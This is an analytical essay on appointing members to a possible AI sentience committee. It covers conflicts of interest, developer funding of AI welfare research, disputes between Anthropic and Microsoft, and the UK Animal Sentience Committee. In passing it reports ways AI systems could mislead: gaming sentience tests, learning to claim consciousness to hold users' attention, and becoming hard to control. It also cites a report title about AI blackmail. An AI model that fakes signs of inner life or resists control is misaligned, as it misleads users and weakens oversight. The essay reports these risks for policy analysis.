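# Appointment, independence and conflicts of interest on AI sentience committees

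## What a sentience committee does and what counts as a conflict of interest

A sentience committee is a standing body of experts that advises public authorities on which beings may be able to feel, or on how policy affects those that can. Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain, pleasure, fear and comfort. It differs from intelligence, and a system could in principle have a great deal of one and none of the other. The United Kingdom has such a committee for animals, and a minister chooses its members.

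A government that wanted the same kind of advice about AI would immediately face a staffing problem. Developers, the companies that build and sell AI models, have much of the detailed knowledge of AI systems, but they also have a financial stake in the answer. The appointing authority (the person or body with the legal power to choose members) has to decide whether people who work for developers or take their money may serve, and on what terms. Drug regulators, embryo research bodies and science academies have faced similar choices.

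### What the committee would have to decide

Nobody can currently prove whether an AI system is sentient, so the committee needs a weaker question, such as whether the system is a "sentience candidate". Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defines the term in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). The evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions against them. A system that falls short can still be an "investigation priority" if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity already affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

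The committee's basic job would be this sorting. It would also have to decide what counts as evidence of sentience, which is unusually difficult for AI. Birch describes a "gaming problem" in which an AI system or its designer may learn the list of signs of sentience, making those signs much weaker evidence. For example, a chatbot trained on many human descriptions of pain can produce a good one on request. Birch puts more trust in internal features that theories of consciousness treat as important and that the system has learned without anyone building them in. Finding those features probably requires looking inside the model, and Birch notes that technology companies tend to resist such openness.

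If a government also adopted Birch's licensing proposal, companies whose work carried even a small risk of creating sentience candidates would need a licence, and an independent panel would evaluate their reasons for doing the work. He takes the model from animal research in the UK, where panel members see plans that they must keep confidential.

Findings like these could be expensive, since the restrictions they might lead to range from licences to a ban on research. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. Birch observes that a moratorium broad enough to include large language models would cover virtually the entire AI sector. According to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has said that if consciousness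 started to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop development until they could design it out.

A developer might also profit from a finding that its AI is sentient. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, warns in IBTimes UK's *Is Big Tech Teaching Machines To Be Conscious?* that companies could turn uncertainty about AI consciousness into hype and sell "a next level of AI cleverness". Andrzej Porębski, who studies AI and law at Jagiellonian University, expects firms to use belief in AI consciousness to shift blame from themselves to the machine, according to the BBC, as cited in *Is AI conscious?* (2026). So a committee member who works for a developer has a reason to be biased, but we can't tell from her employment alone which finding she will favour.

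### Whether any country has one

No country appears to have a standing sentience committee whose mandate covers AI, though the best evidence is indirect. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 30 countries and the European Union, as of December 2025, on how prepared they were for the possibility of sentient AI. The UK scored highest overall, with 49 out of 100. One of the six categories, "Institutional Engagement", covers dedicated bodies, funded programmes and civil society activity. The average score in that category was 20.39, with the United States at 45, Japan at 42, France at 38, the UK at 35 and the EU at 25.

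A country can score fairly high in that category without having a sentience body. China also got 35, which Rost attributes to compulsory AI ethics committees that deal with security, competitiveness and social stability. The only standing sentience body he discusses is the British one for animals, which he says could in principle be extended to non-biological entities.

The scores deserve little weight. Language models produced the first versions and reviewers then revised them, with no independent blind scoring. Among jurisdictions that Rost scored three or more times, the overall result typically moved by about four points between runs, enough to erase the UK's lead over the EU (46.75) and the US (45.25). Rost declares in the paper that he heads the organisation that made the index, but he does not mention that it has a sister body that lobbies on AI consciousness policy. That link appears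 in the Harder Problem Action Fund's *A governance window for AI welfare in the EU AI Act*. People close to a campaign for readiness have some reason to find the world unready. This matters less for the narrow question of whether a committee exists, because a national AI sentience committee would be hard to miss, and Rost reports none.

Governments have AI panels, but not for assessing sentience. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* describes a British group that advises on the responsible use of AI. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced a committee to review government agencies' high-risk uses of AI.

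### Experts, citizens and who picks the experts

Under Birch's proposal, an expert panel judges whether a system is a sentience candidate. A citizens' panel, a random sample of the public, then judges which precautions are proportionate to the risk. He wants at least 150 citizens, who hear evidence together and deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. The citizens ask whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. They may bring in extra members to speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, including, one day, AI systems. Elected politicians keep the power to adopt, amend or overturn what the panel recommends.

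He proposes the split to avoid what he calls the "tyranny of expert values". When British scientific advisers urged the government to close schools in March 2020, they were implicitly weighing harm to children against harm to people at high risk from COVID-19. Birch objects that a small group of scientists made this trade-off with their own values, without an inclusive democratic process, though he does not claim they made it wrongly. He thinks adding ethicists would not fix this, because they can explain a conflict of values but have no special authority to settle it.

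The scheme selects citizens by random draw, but it cannot select consciousness scientists that way. Someone has to decide which disciplines count and who is good enough in each, and dividing the work between experts and citizens does not settle who should decide. The choice matters more because applying the terms "realistic possibility" and "irresponsible to ignore" takes judgement as well as technical knowledge. Birch concedes that questions at the edge of sentience mix science and values with no sharp line between them.

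In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Birch criticised a 1994 task force on patients in a vegetative state, who wake and sleep but show no clear voluntary behaviour. The task force declared that these patients could not feel pain, reasoning that pain depends on mechanisms in the cortex that were inactive in them. Other scientists hold that evolutionarily older structures in the midbrain, which often still work in these patients, may be enough for simple experiences. Researchers have since obtained yes-or-no answers from some patients with this diagnosis by scanning their brains while asking them to imagine playing tennis for "yes". Birch presumes that the task force feared the consequences of admitting that the patients might feel something, but this is a critic's interpretation. Different members might have signed the same text, though a group that included a convinced midbrain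 theorist would have found it harder to sound so sure.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Rost points to two serious analyses that start from the same theory and reach opposite conclusions about current AI systems. The theory holds that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information to many specialised processes at once. An appointing authority that seats the researchers behind only one of these analyses has largely decided the committee's answer.

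Experts also influence the citizens' half, because someone must draw up the shortlist of options. Experts did this for Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly on climate policy, and it seemed to Birch that some radical options had dropped out. He would publish the list in advance and let stakeholders force additions.

Developers would be among those stakeholders. Birch argues that when a procedure may lead to new rules for an industry, it should involve that industry's representatives, alongside people who speak for the affected animals. His argument is about proportionality, where the cost to a business is a proper consideration. It does not carry over to the expert panel, because whether a system might suffer does not depend on what the answer would cost its maker.

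### Kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a personal stake, usually financial, that could bias a member's judgement on the committee's business or could reasonably appear to. It depends on the member's position rather than her conduct, so a member who owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if she is scrupulous. Prejudice in a member without a personal stake is a different fault.

Employment by an AI company is the clearest conflict of interest, because salary, promotion and confidentiality duties tie the member to the company. But the people these companies hire to work on machine consciousness also have the knowledge a committee would want. Google DeepMind has hired the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin for such work, and Anthropic and Meta have recruited in the same area, according to Futurism's *Anthropic and DeepMind Now Quietly Investigating AI Consciousness*.

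Shareholding gives a person a stake in a company even if she has never worked there. She can end it by selling, although shares in an unlisted company may be hard to sell. Consultants receive fees for particular pieces of work, and the strength of the tie depends on the size and date of those fees. A single paid talk five years ago is a weaker tie than a monthly retainer. A laboratory that depends on one company's research grants has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, because the laboratory will need to apply again. This conflict is easier to dismiss because the money usually goes to a university and pays for staff and equipment.

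Past employment is harder to assess. A former employee no longer draws a salary but may still hold shares, owe the company confidentiality, have friends there or hope to go back. One who left angry may be biased against the company.

An intellectual commitment is a position that a member has already defended in public and may be reluctant to give up. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. Jeff Sebo of New York University publicly advocates for AI welfare. Any of the three might find it awkward to sign a report that contradicted their position. But members can't remove an intellectual commitment by selling an asset or waiting out a fixed period, and in a field without a settled theory, having defended a view is a large part of what makes someone an expert. A rule against such commitments would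 exclude most people who have written on the subject, including Birch. It is more workable to appoint members with opposed commitments.

### Tools for handling conflicts

The tools differ mainly in how much of a conflicted member's knowledge the committee gives up.

| Tool | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The member files a declaration of interests, a written statement of jobs, payments, holdings and ties, which the committee often publishes | The stake stays where it was |
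| Recusal | The member withdraws from any matter in which she has a conflict | Little use if the conflict touches everything |
| Waiver | An official lets the member take part despite a known conflict, usually because her expertise is scarce | In a small field, nearly everyone's expertise is scarce |
| Non-voting seat | The member speaks and answers questions but does not vote | She can still steer the discussion |
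| Cap on numbers | The rules limit how many members may have ties to industry | A few persuasive members may be enough |
| Cooling-off period | The person must wait a set time after a tie ends before she can serve | Her knowledge of the technology ages while she waits |
| Exclusion | People with a given tie cannot serve at all | The committee loses what only insiders know |

Recusal suits a committee that reviews products one at a time, because an adviser with shares in one drug company can sit out the discussion of that company's drug. Questions about AI sentience would often affect several companies at once. Rival chatbots use the same basic design, the transformer, so a finding about that design would bear on all their makers, and an employee of any one of them would have to miss much of the committee's work. For current employees, the realistic options are therefore probably a non-voting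 seat, a cap on their number, or exclusion.

### Independence from industry and from government

These tools mostly guard against capture, which is when a public body comes to serve the industry it should be judging. A committee can be independent of industry and still depend on the government that appoints it, funds it and can abolish it.

Governments also have a stake in what a committee concludes. Birch imagines a citizens' panel that recommends a moratorium on AI while the government holds an electoral mandate to invest in it. A minister in that position would have a reason to prefer reassuring experts. Control of the agenda matters too. Metzinger served from 2018 to 2020 on an expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. Birch reports that Metzinger grew frustrated when long-term risks, including artificial suffering, were dismissed as "mere science fiction".

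Existing AI bodies show that a committee can be independent of developers without being independent of government. Australia's review committee draws its experts from across government, which keeps out developers' staff but leaves it tied to the state. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* lists a deputy director in Kenya's ICT ministry as that country's member and the chief technology officer of Sony as Japan's. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN and its telecommunications agency convene, is independent of neither governments nor developers. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and the chief executive of Salesforce chair it together, and its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. That membership may be reasonable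 for a body concerned with infrastructure and adoption, but it would be poorly suited to finding out whether AI products can suffer.

Strengthening one kind of independence can also weaken the other. A rule that bars developers' staff shrinks the pool of candidates, and if the pool is already small, the preferences of whoever chooses from the rest have more influence on who is appointed.

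## Who studies AI sentience and who pays for the work

A committee on AI sentience would recruit from a small field, whose researchers work at AI companies, non-profits and universities. Many have taught, hired or funded one another, or written papers together. Whoever picks the members needs to know about these links, which job titles often don't reveal.

### Researchers inside the companies

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, hired Kyle Fish in September 2024 as its first researcher on AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems have interests that people could harm. Fish had earlier co-founded Eleos AI, a non-profit that works on the same question, according to Observer's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* (2025). A year after he arrived, Anthropic advertised a second post, with a salary of $315,000 to $340,000, to run technical studies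 and design ways to reduce harm to the models. The programme has also led Anthropic to give Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to leave abusive conversations, after the company saw what it called "a pattern of apparent distress".

Two philosophers at Anthropic work on how Claude behaves. Observer reports that Amanda Askell joined in 2021 after working at OpenAI, and that Joe Carlsmith joined later after seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Their work is relevant to sentience because a model's statements about its own feelings depend partly on how its developer trains it to talk.

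Iason Gabriel leads Google DeepMind's work on AI and morality. The company also recruited the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin, who has said he will work on machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. Before hiring him, DeepMind had advertised in 2024 for a scientist to study machine cognition and consciousness, according to Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has called model welfare "a very important topic", but his remark is weak evidence of how much work Meta does on it.

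The companies also influence people who don't yet work for them. Robert Long, the philosopher who runs Eleos, told Observer that the academic job market in philosophy remains difficult and stressful. A young philosopher of mind on the committee might hope to work at Anthropic or DeepMind one day, and would then have a reason to avoid offending either. An ordinary declaration of interests covers current and past jobs, so it would miss this. The committee could also ask members to report job applications and offers, and could make them wait after their term before joining a developer.

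Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks the companies are hiring serious people who "probe the issues", not just publicists. He is well placed to judge, but he once taught Shevlin. Such links are common in a small field and would rarely justify keeping someone off a committee, but they matter when members assess each other's work.

### Eleos, the universities and Claude

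Eleos often works with the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University. In June 2026 the two organizations held a discussion of AI consciousness and a papal encyclical on AI, moderated by Long and Jeff Sebo, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. They had earlier produced one of the field's main policy documents together.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems may well be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, meaning by about 2035. A robustly agentic system would pursue goals through something like beliefs, desires and planning, and on some moral theories this would be enough for it to matter for its own sake. Its ten authors include Jonathan Birch and David Chalmers of New York University, who formulated the "hard problem" of consciousness. The paper recommends that companies acknowledge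 the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, and that each leading company appoint an AI welfare officer.

Other academics are more doubtful. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks conscious AI is far off and may be impossible. Colin Allen, who studies animal and machine cognition at the University of California, Santa Barbara, points out that AI systems lack a nervous system and the biochemistry behind human emotion. He told the New York Times that this probably limits how humanlike they can become (Metz, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief warns against teaching AI systems to act humanlike*).

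Eleos also helps Anthropic interview Claude about its preferences, well-being and consciousness, according to *The AI Welfare Movement’s Uncertainty Principle*. Eleos was in an awkward position as an outside assessor of Claude 4 because Fish, its co-founder, was leading Anthropic's welfare work.

This probably happened because the field is small. Anthropic launched an official model welfare programme a few months after hiring Fish. The Decoder's *Anthropic begins research into whether advanced AI could have experiences* reports that the programme was to look into models' preferences and possible signs of distress. An outside check on that work required people who had thought about how to question a language model on such subjects, and the organisation Fish had just left had many of them. A firm with no connection to Fish would have looked more independent but might have known much less about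 the subject.

Before relying on the assessment, an appointing authority should find out whether Anthropic paid for it, which versions of the model Eleos could test, and whether Eleos could publish without Anthropic's approval. The personal connection would remain even if the answers were satisfactory. If Long served on a sentience committee, he should at least sit out any discussion of the Claude 4 assessment, because he would be judging his own organisation's work.

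Long wrote in May 2025 that people should treat a model's statements about itself with caution, but that interviewing models is still worthwhile. Their answers may become more meaningful as the models improve, and the habit of asking sets a precedent in case AI does become conscious. The essay on the welfare movement is more critical of the practice, and suggests it may be like a pastry chef asking his croissant if it is flaky.

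### Anthropic's money and the 2024 report

Anthropic funded "initial research" that led to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which Long and colleagues call an independent report. They thank the company in their acknowledgements but don't say there how much it gave, when or to whom.

The acknowledgements show other links. Askell and Sam Bowman, who leads safety research at Anthropic, gave feedback on the report or discussed it with the authors. So did Carlsmith, who had not yet joined the company. Transformer found two OpenAI employees in the acknowledgements. Fish already worked at Anthropic when the report came out, but according to a footnote, he had done his share of the work at Eleos before he moved.

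Anthropic paid for early research behind the report, which recommended that developers appoint someone to work on AI welfare. It then hired one of the report's authors to do that work and, according to The Decoder, drew on the report for its later welfare programme. A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic had bought itself an academic justification. But a company that was sincerely worried about the problem would probably also have funded the few people who knew about the subject and tried to hire one.

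The report's contents help somewhat in deciding between these readings. The report recommends that companies give outside experts access to new models before release and publish details of any training that biases what a model says about itself. It also says that laws on AI welfare deserve serious consideration and that outside bodies may eventually need to set the standards. It is not obvious that a company would pay for recommendations like these. But the three main steps are voluntary, and the companies would carry them out themselves.

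### What developers could lose and gain

AI developers could face large costs if people came to believe that AI systems were sentient. Anthropic raised this possibility when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Estimates value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company told investors wide acceptance of AI sentience could lead to new regulation, public pressure and campaigns that restrict its business. The company also said it might adopt safeguards of its own that go beyond the law. The filing confirms that Anthropic sees a financial stake in the question. It doesn't mean that the company expects any of these outcomes, since companies list remote dangers in such filings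 partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

*When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, suggests that trillions of dollars of AI assets could become unusable if society came to believe that AI matters morally. That figure is speculative. The everyday costs are easier to picture. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* points out that most of the AI companies' revenue comes from businesses that want fast, accurate work without breaks. Few of those customers would pay extra for a worker that might need protection.

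Routine engineering could also become contentious. Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Position*, a paper against AI welfare research presented at the machine learning conference ICML. If a model can be harmed, releasing it for anyone to copy might create more beings that suffer. Correcting a false belief inside it might count as manipulation. Training it on human ratings of its answers, a standard way to make chatbots helpful, might count as tampering with its values.

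Developers could also benefit from talk of sentience, both through hype and through what Xiao and colleagues call an "accountability shield". This shield includes the blame-shifting that Porębski expects, in which a company presents a chatbot's errors as the model's own preferences. A company could also refuse an outside audit on the ground that probing the model's internal states would be invasive or disrespectful. Such a refusal should particularly worry a sentience committee, which would need the same access to find out whether the model had any welfare to protect.

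Users' attachment to a model could also be worth money to the company that makes it. Claude Opus 3 had fans by the time Anthropic retired it in early 2026. The company interviewed the model about its retirement and set up a blog for it after it expressed a wish to share its thoughts. About 200 people attended a funeral in San Francisco for another retired model, Claude Sonnet 3. In its filing, Anthropic describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home often push for it at work. A user who thinks Claude may have an inner life could be slower to switch to a rival, even if nobody planned it. Long and colleagues note that if a company trains a model to hold users' attention, and claims of consciousness do this better than denials, the model may learn to make such claims.

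Lasting uncertainty about AI sentience might suit a developer best. Fish has said that most of Anthropic's welfare measures will stay cheap for now and interfere little with users. While the science remains open, a developer can use such measures to show concern at little expense, and a firm answer in either direction would take that option away. This is a guess about incentives and doesn't show what anyone at Anthropic wants.

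Appointing people from several companies would not make these interests cancel out. Microsoft, for example, competes with Anthropic in AI research and sells it computing power. The New Republic reports that many people believe Microsoft is one of two customers that together provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A Microsoft employee on a sentience committee would have trouble working out her own conflict of interest and explaining it on a disclosure form, because her employer gains in some ways when Anthropic does well and in other ways when it does badly.

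People at the same company can still disagree widely about whether an AI model is conscious. Fish has described an internal discussion in which estimates of the chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was conscious ranged from 0.15% to 15%.

### The complaint about Microsoft's paper

In 2026 Mustafa Suleyman and other Microsoft researchers published a paper on the risks of "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that appear conscious whether or not they are. They rank emotional dependence and the loss of personal autonomy as the most likely harms. The less likely harms they list include the loss of medical, scientific and economic progress if worries about sentience led to a pause in AI research.

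*Microsoft AI CEO’s “Seemingly Conscious AI Risk”*, an online critique, objects that the researchers whose work it criticizes disclose that they all work for Microsoft but don't call this a conflict of interest. Legal or social protections for AI would cost companies like Microsoft money, so readers should learn at the outset that the researchers have a stake. The critic also claims that they all own Microsoft shares, but offers no evidence.

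This complaint is weaker than it looks, because the researchers disclosed the main fact and most readers can work out why Microsoft might dislike AI rights. Calling this a conflict of interest would have been better practice, but would have told readers little they couldn't infer.

The critic's point about the survey is stronger. The Microsoft researchers relied partly on the views of 14 experts from the "AI Futures and Responsible AI functions" of an unnamed technology company. If that company was Microsoft, they were surveying their own colleagues, and readers had no way to know. A committee could easily make the same mistake if it required declarations of interest from its members but not from the people whose evidence it used.

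The critic also complains that the researchers examine only the danger of seeing consciousness where there is none, and ignore the danger of missing it where it exists. Long and colleagues treat both errors as potentially grave. The narrower scope suits Microsoft, but it also follows from the subject the researchers chose, and we can't tell whether they chose it for that reason. A committee could avoid much of this argument by asking everyone to disclose facts, such as their employers, shareholdings and sources of data, and having an official decide whether these amount to a conflict of interest.

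### Suleyman's essay and the replies

Suleyman (2026) went further in September. *A warning about 'model welfare'* states flatly that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He mainly criticizes the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude, which treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argues that Anthropic's reasoning is circular, because the company trains Claude on speculation about its inner life, Claude repeats it, and people then take the repetition as a sign that Claude may have one. He also objects to the humanlike character that Anthropic encourages in Claude, and argues that consciousness is very likely biological. He warns that a system that believes it has rights might be impossible to control.

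Suleyman runs the AI division of a competitor of Anthropic, and his employer could lose money if AI gained protections. Neither fact shows whether the circularity argument is right. Anthropic has published the constitution, so anyone can compare it with what Claude says about itself. His argument about biology rests on contested science, so the research he cites deserves more weight than his opinion as a company executive.

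Microsoft's AI chief called Anthropic's leaders thoughtful and principled people who had made a mistake, according to CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*. Metz reports that Anthropic did not respond when the New York Times asked for comment.

Long and colleagues had already accepted part of Suleyman's argument two years earlier. They warned that a language model's statements about itself may only reflect its training, and recommended weighing them alongside other evidence, especially evidence about the system's inner workings. Suleyman wants developers to remove all speculation about consciousness from training documents, whereas Long and colleagues want models to give measured answers with rough degrees of confidence, and oppose training a model simply to deny that it could be conscious. Such a denial would be as much a product of training as Claude's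 uncertainty, and a committee could learn nothing from either.

Suleyman answered his critics on 1 November. The L.A. Times reports that he was surprised by how many people took AI rights seriously. He said that new evidence could change his mind, and that anyone with evidence that AI systems are conscious today must make it public immediately. The newspaper's account of his reply covers the substance of the dispute and does not mention Microsoft's financial stake. His demand would put a committee member who works for a developer in a difficult position, since she might find such evidence at work and owe her employer confidentiality.

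### The argument that nobody can measure AI welfare

The ICML paper criticizes the field on different grounds. Xiao and colleagues argue that the signs researchers look for can't reveal whether AI systems could have inner states, and they take no position on that question. The paper's full title calls AI welfare "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of indifference to whether something is true.

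They give two reasons. The first is that developers control both the system and the signs used to assess it. They can train a chatbot to express more or less distress, and they can adjust its internal activity. Whoever runs the assessment can also choose measures that the system will pass or fail. The second reason is that mistakes are hard to notice. People find out when a safety measure fails because someone gets hurt or loses money, but a welfare measure can fail with no visible effect, so nobody learns that it was wrong.

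Doctors can assess pain by checking whether several independent tests agree, but such agreement may be weaker evidence of sentience in an AI system. Xiao and colleagues argue that a person can lie on a questionnaire but can't also change her stress hormones and brain scans to match the lie. Training can shape an AI system to pass all the tests together, so their agreement may only show that the same process shaped every result.

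The argument is strong against interviews and other behavioural tests. It is weaker against the learned internal features that Birch prefers, though the gaming problem he describes could return once a committee published its list of signs. Long and colleagues concede that the first assessment methods will probably be unreliable, but they prefer these methods to gut reactions and neglect, and expect them to improve. Xiao and colleagues deny that the methods can improve without some outside check, and neither side can yet settle the matter.

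### Whether taking sides should disqualify anyone

Almost everyone in this dispute, including the doubters, has a public position to defend, and some people's livelihoods depend on theirs. Eleos would have little reason to exist if everyone agreed that AI could never be sentient. Xiao and colleagues write that funding gives more researchers an incentive to work on AI welfare. They list Anthropic's fellowship programme and the Digital Sentience Fund, which belongs to the philanthropic organisation Longview. A rule about developers' money would cover the fellowship programme but not the fund.

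People who announced their verdict years ago may fear the embarrassment of changing their minds, and so read the evidence selectively without noticing. The public may also reasonably distrust the same verdict when it comes from them again. These risks are the best case for keeping such people off the committee.

Seth's case shows how badly a ban on members who have committed to a position could work. Suleyman cites him in support of the view that consciousness may arise only in living things. Long and colleagues quote him too, because he also thinks it unwise to dismiss conscious AI. These positions are consistent, and a committee would benefit from a member who holds both. An official who had to classify Seth as "for" or "against" AI sentience would misdescribe him either way, and the ban would exclude him for either position.

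People with no opinion on AI sentience would be hard to find. Transformer cites a survey of members of the main scientific association for consciousness research, in which 67% of respondents said that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. In a separate survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems will be conscious. Both questions concern possible or future machines, so people who gave the same answer could still disagree about any system on sale today.

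A member who has argued that AI could be sentient in principle can still judge a particular system on the evidence. But if she has already declared that system sentient, or helped carry out the assessment under review, she has a much closer interest in the answer and should withdraw from that case.

Under Birch's definition, a sentience candidate must have a realistic possibility of sentience. The 2024 report "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" argues that near-future AI systems may have a realistic possibility of consciousness, so its ten authors have already answered part of the committee's question, at least for AI in general. They have not said which systems qualify, or whether the evidence about any of them meets the rest of Birch's definition. Some of them think AI welfare in the near term is quite likely, while others commit only to a chance high enough to justify the report's modest recommendations.

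An appointing authority could ask every candidate what evidence would change her mind. Suleyman says evidence could change his, but he doesn't say what kind. Someone who fully accepted the argument of Xiao and colleagues might have to answer that no available test could change hers. She would reject a finding that a system is not sentient as firmly as a finding that it is. One such member would be useful because she would challenge every weak measure the committee proposed, but a committee made up entirely of such members would have no findings to report.

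The authority also has to decide what counts as balance. Appointing equal numbers of believers and doubters would make the field look evenly divided even if it isn't. Seeking strong advocates on each side might also bring in someone from Anthropic and someone from Microsoft, along with the financial stakes the authority had hoped to avoid. It would do better to look for opposing views among people without such stakes.

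### Ten authors under three rules

The ten authors of *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* make a good test of how much a conflict rule would cost. In 2024 they gave these affiliations:

| Affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Eleos AI | Robert Long, Kathleen Finlinson |
| Eleos AI and Anthropic | Kyle Fish |
| New York University | Jeff Sebo, Jacob Pfau, Toni Sims, David Chalmers |
| University of Oxford | Patrick Butlin |
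| Stanford University | Jacqueline Harding |
| London School of Economics | Jonathan Birch |

Suppose first that a government bans developers' current employees from the committee, as the EU does for its AI scientific panel. This would exclude Fish and leave nine people. The committee would lose the person who knows most about how welfare research works inside a company, but it could still invite him to give evidence.

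If the ban also covered past employees, the number would stay at nine, because no other author listed a developer as an affiliation. The true number may be lower, since affiliations show only where people worked at the time of publication. Some may have worked for a developer earlier or joined one since 2024. The wider ban would matter most to Fish, because it would still exclude him if he left Anthropic, while a ban on current employees alone would not.

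The third rule excludes anyone whose work a developer has funded, and its effect depends on what "funded" means. If the rule covers only people who personally received Anthropic's money, the acknowledgements don't show how many it removes, because they don't name the recipients. If it covers everyone who did substantial research for the report, it removes the two lead authors and the six main authors, including Fish, but not Birch and Chalmers, who contributed guidance, feedback and editing. If it covers everyone who put their name to a report that grew out of the funded research, it removes all ten.

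| Rule | Authors who could serve |
|---|---|
| No current employees of developers | 9 |
| No current or past employees | 9, on the published affiliations |
| Also nobody who personally received developer money | Unknown |
| Also nobody who did substantial research for the report | 2 |
| Also nobody who signed the report | 0 |

So the choice of a single word could decide whether the committee may include Birch, who devised the test it would probably apply. His part in the report was small, and the money went to earlier research that he may have had nothing to do with. Such a tie is a reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that Birch, or any of the other nine, reached a conclusion because of Anthropic's money. The acknowledgements cover only one report and don't list shares, consulting fees or grants for other work, so the authority would have to ask each author about these directly.

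The strictest version of the funding rule would also change the balance of opinion. It would remove ten people who take near-term AI consciousness seriously. Seth and Godfrey-Smith, who both give more weight to biology, had no part in the report and could stay unless they had developer funding of their own. A government might adopt the rule only to keep Anthropic's money out, but it would also exclude many of the best-known people who think AI sentience is a serious possibility.

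## The UK Animal Sentience Committee: members chosen by a minister

When Parliament set up the United Kingdom's Animal Sentience Committee, it left the membership to a minister instead of writing conflict-of-interest rules into law. Under section 1 of the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, the Secretary of State must establish and maintain the committee, appoints its members, and decides the terms of each appointment when making it. In practice, the Secretary of State is the head of the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), which is responsible for farming as well as animal welfare.

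Section 1 doesn't specify how many members the committee should have, what expertise they need, how long they serve or on what grounds a minister may remove them. It also doesn't require a balance between farming and animal protection, and it has no conflict of interest rule. A Secretary of State could appoint three pig farmers, or three campaigners against pig farming, unless a court found the choice irrational.

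The Animal Sentience Committee reports on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm the welfare of animals as sentient beings, and the minister responsible must answer in Parliament within three months. Parliament, rather than the committee, decided which animals are sentient. The list in UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]* covers vertebrates other than humans, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs. The committee says on its website that it does not focus on the definition or philosophical meaning of sentience.

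### The argument over membership

The Bill drew complaints as soon as peers first debated it, in June 2021. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, said he had never seen a worse-drafted Bill in more than 35 years in both Houses, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Forsyth of Drumlean contributions to the Animal Welfare (Sentience)* (2021), which reprints the official record. Much of the later argument was about who would sit on the committee.

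Animal welfare groups worried that farming would take over the committee. Better Deal for Animals (2021), a coalition of 50 of these groups, warned that full ministerial discretion could produce "a narrow committee, dominated by one industry or sector". It backed an amendment from Baroness Hayman of Ullock to guarantee a range of expertise, including veterinary science, agricultural science and ethical review. Baroness Bakewell, a Liberal Democrat who supported the Hayman version, argued that it gave the Secretary of State more flexibility than other amendments, which specified the organisations and people that should have seats (Parallel Parliament, *All 3 Lord Mancroft contributions to the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, 2021).

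Some Conservative peers were more worried about activists. In the UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved on Report*, Lords Mancroft and Marland proposed barring anyone who belonged to "an organisation promoting animal rights", was affiliated with one, or had ever worked for one. The ban would also have covered anyone who had ever received money from one, "whether directly or indirectly". They proposed no similar ban for people with ties to farming. They also wanted the committee to have a chair and between 8 and 11 other members.

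Baroness McIntosh wanted to reserve seats for a vet, for an active farmer or someone who knew livestock production or land management, and for someone who knew slaughterhouses. In a separate amendment, she proposed turning the committee into a corporation outside the Crown. The minister would still have appointed most of its board, but would have had to consult the chair first and could have removed those members only if they were unable or unfit to do the job. Viscount Ridley wanted to put the whole committee inside the Cabinet Office to "reduce conflict over membership". That would probably have reduced conflict, but only by excluding outside members.

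The government responded mainly by circulating a draft of Defra's *Animal Sentience Committee Terms of Reference* (2021) in November 2021, about three weeks before peers voted on amendments. The draft promised 8 to 12 members, recruited by open competition and with a range of expertise. In a briefing that December, *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*, the welfare coalition Better Deal for Animals welcomed "confirmation that its membership will be diverse, experienced and accountable" and stopped asking for membership rules in the Act.

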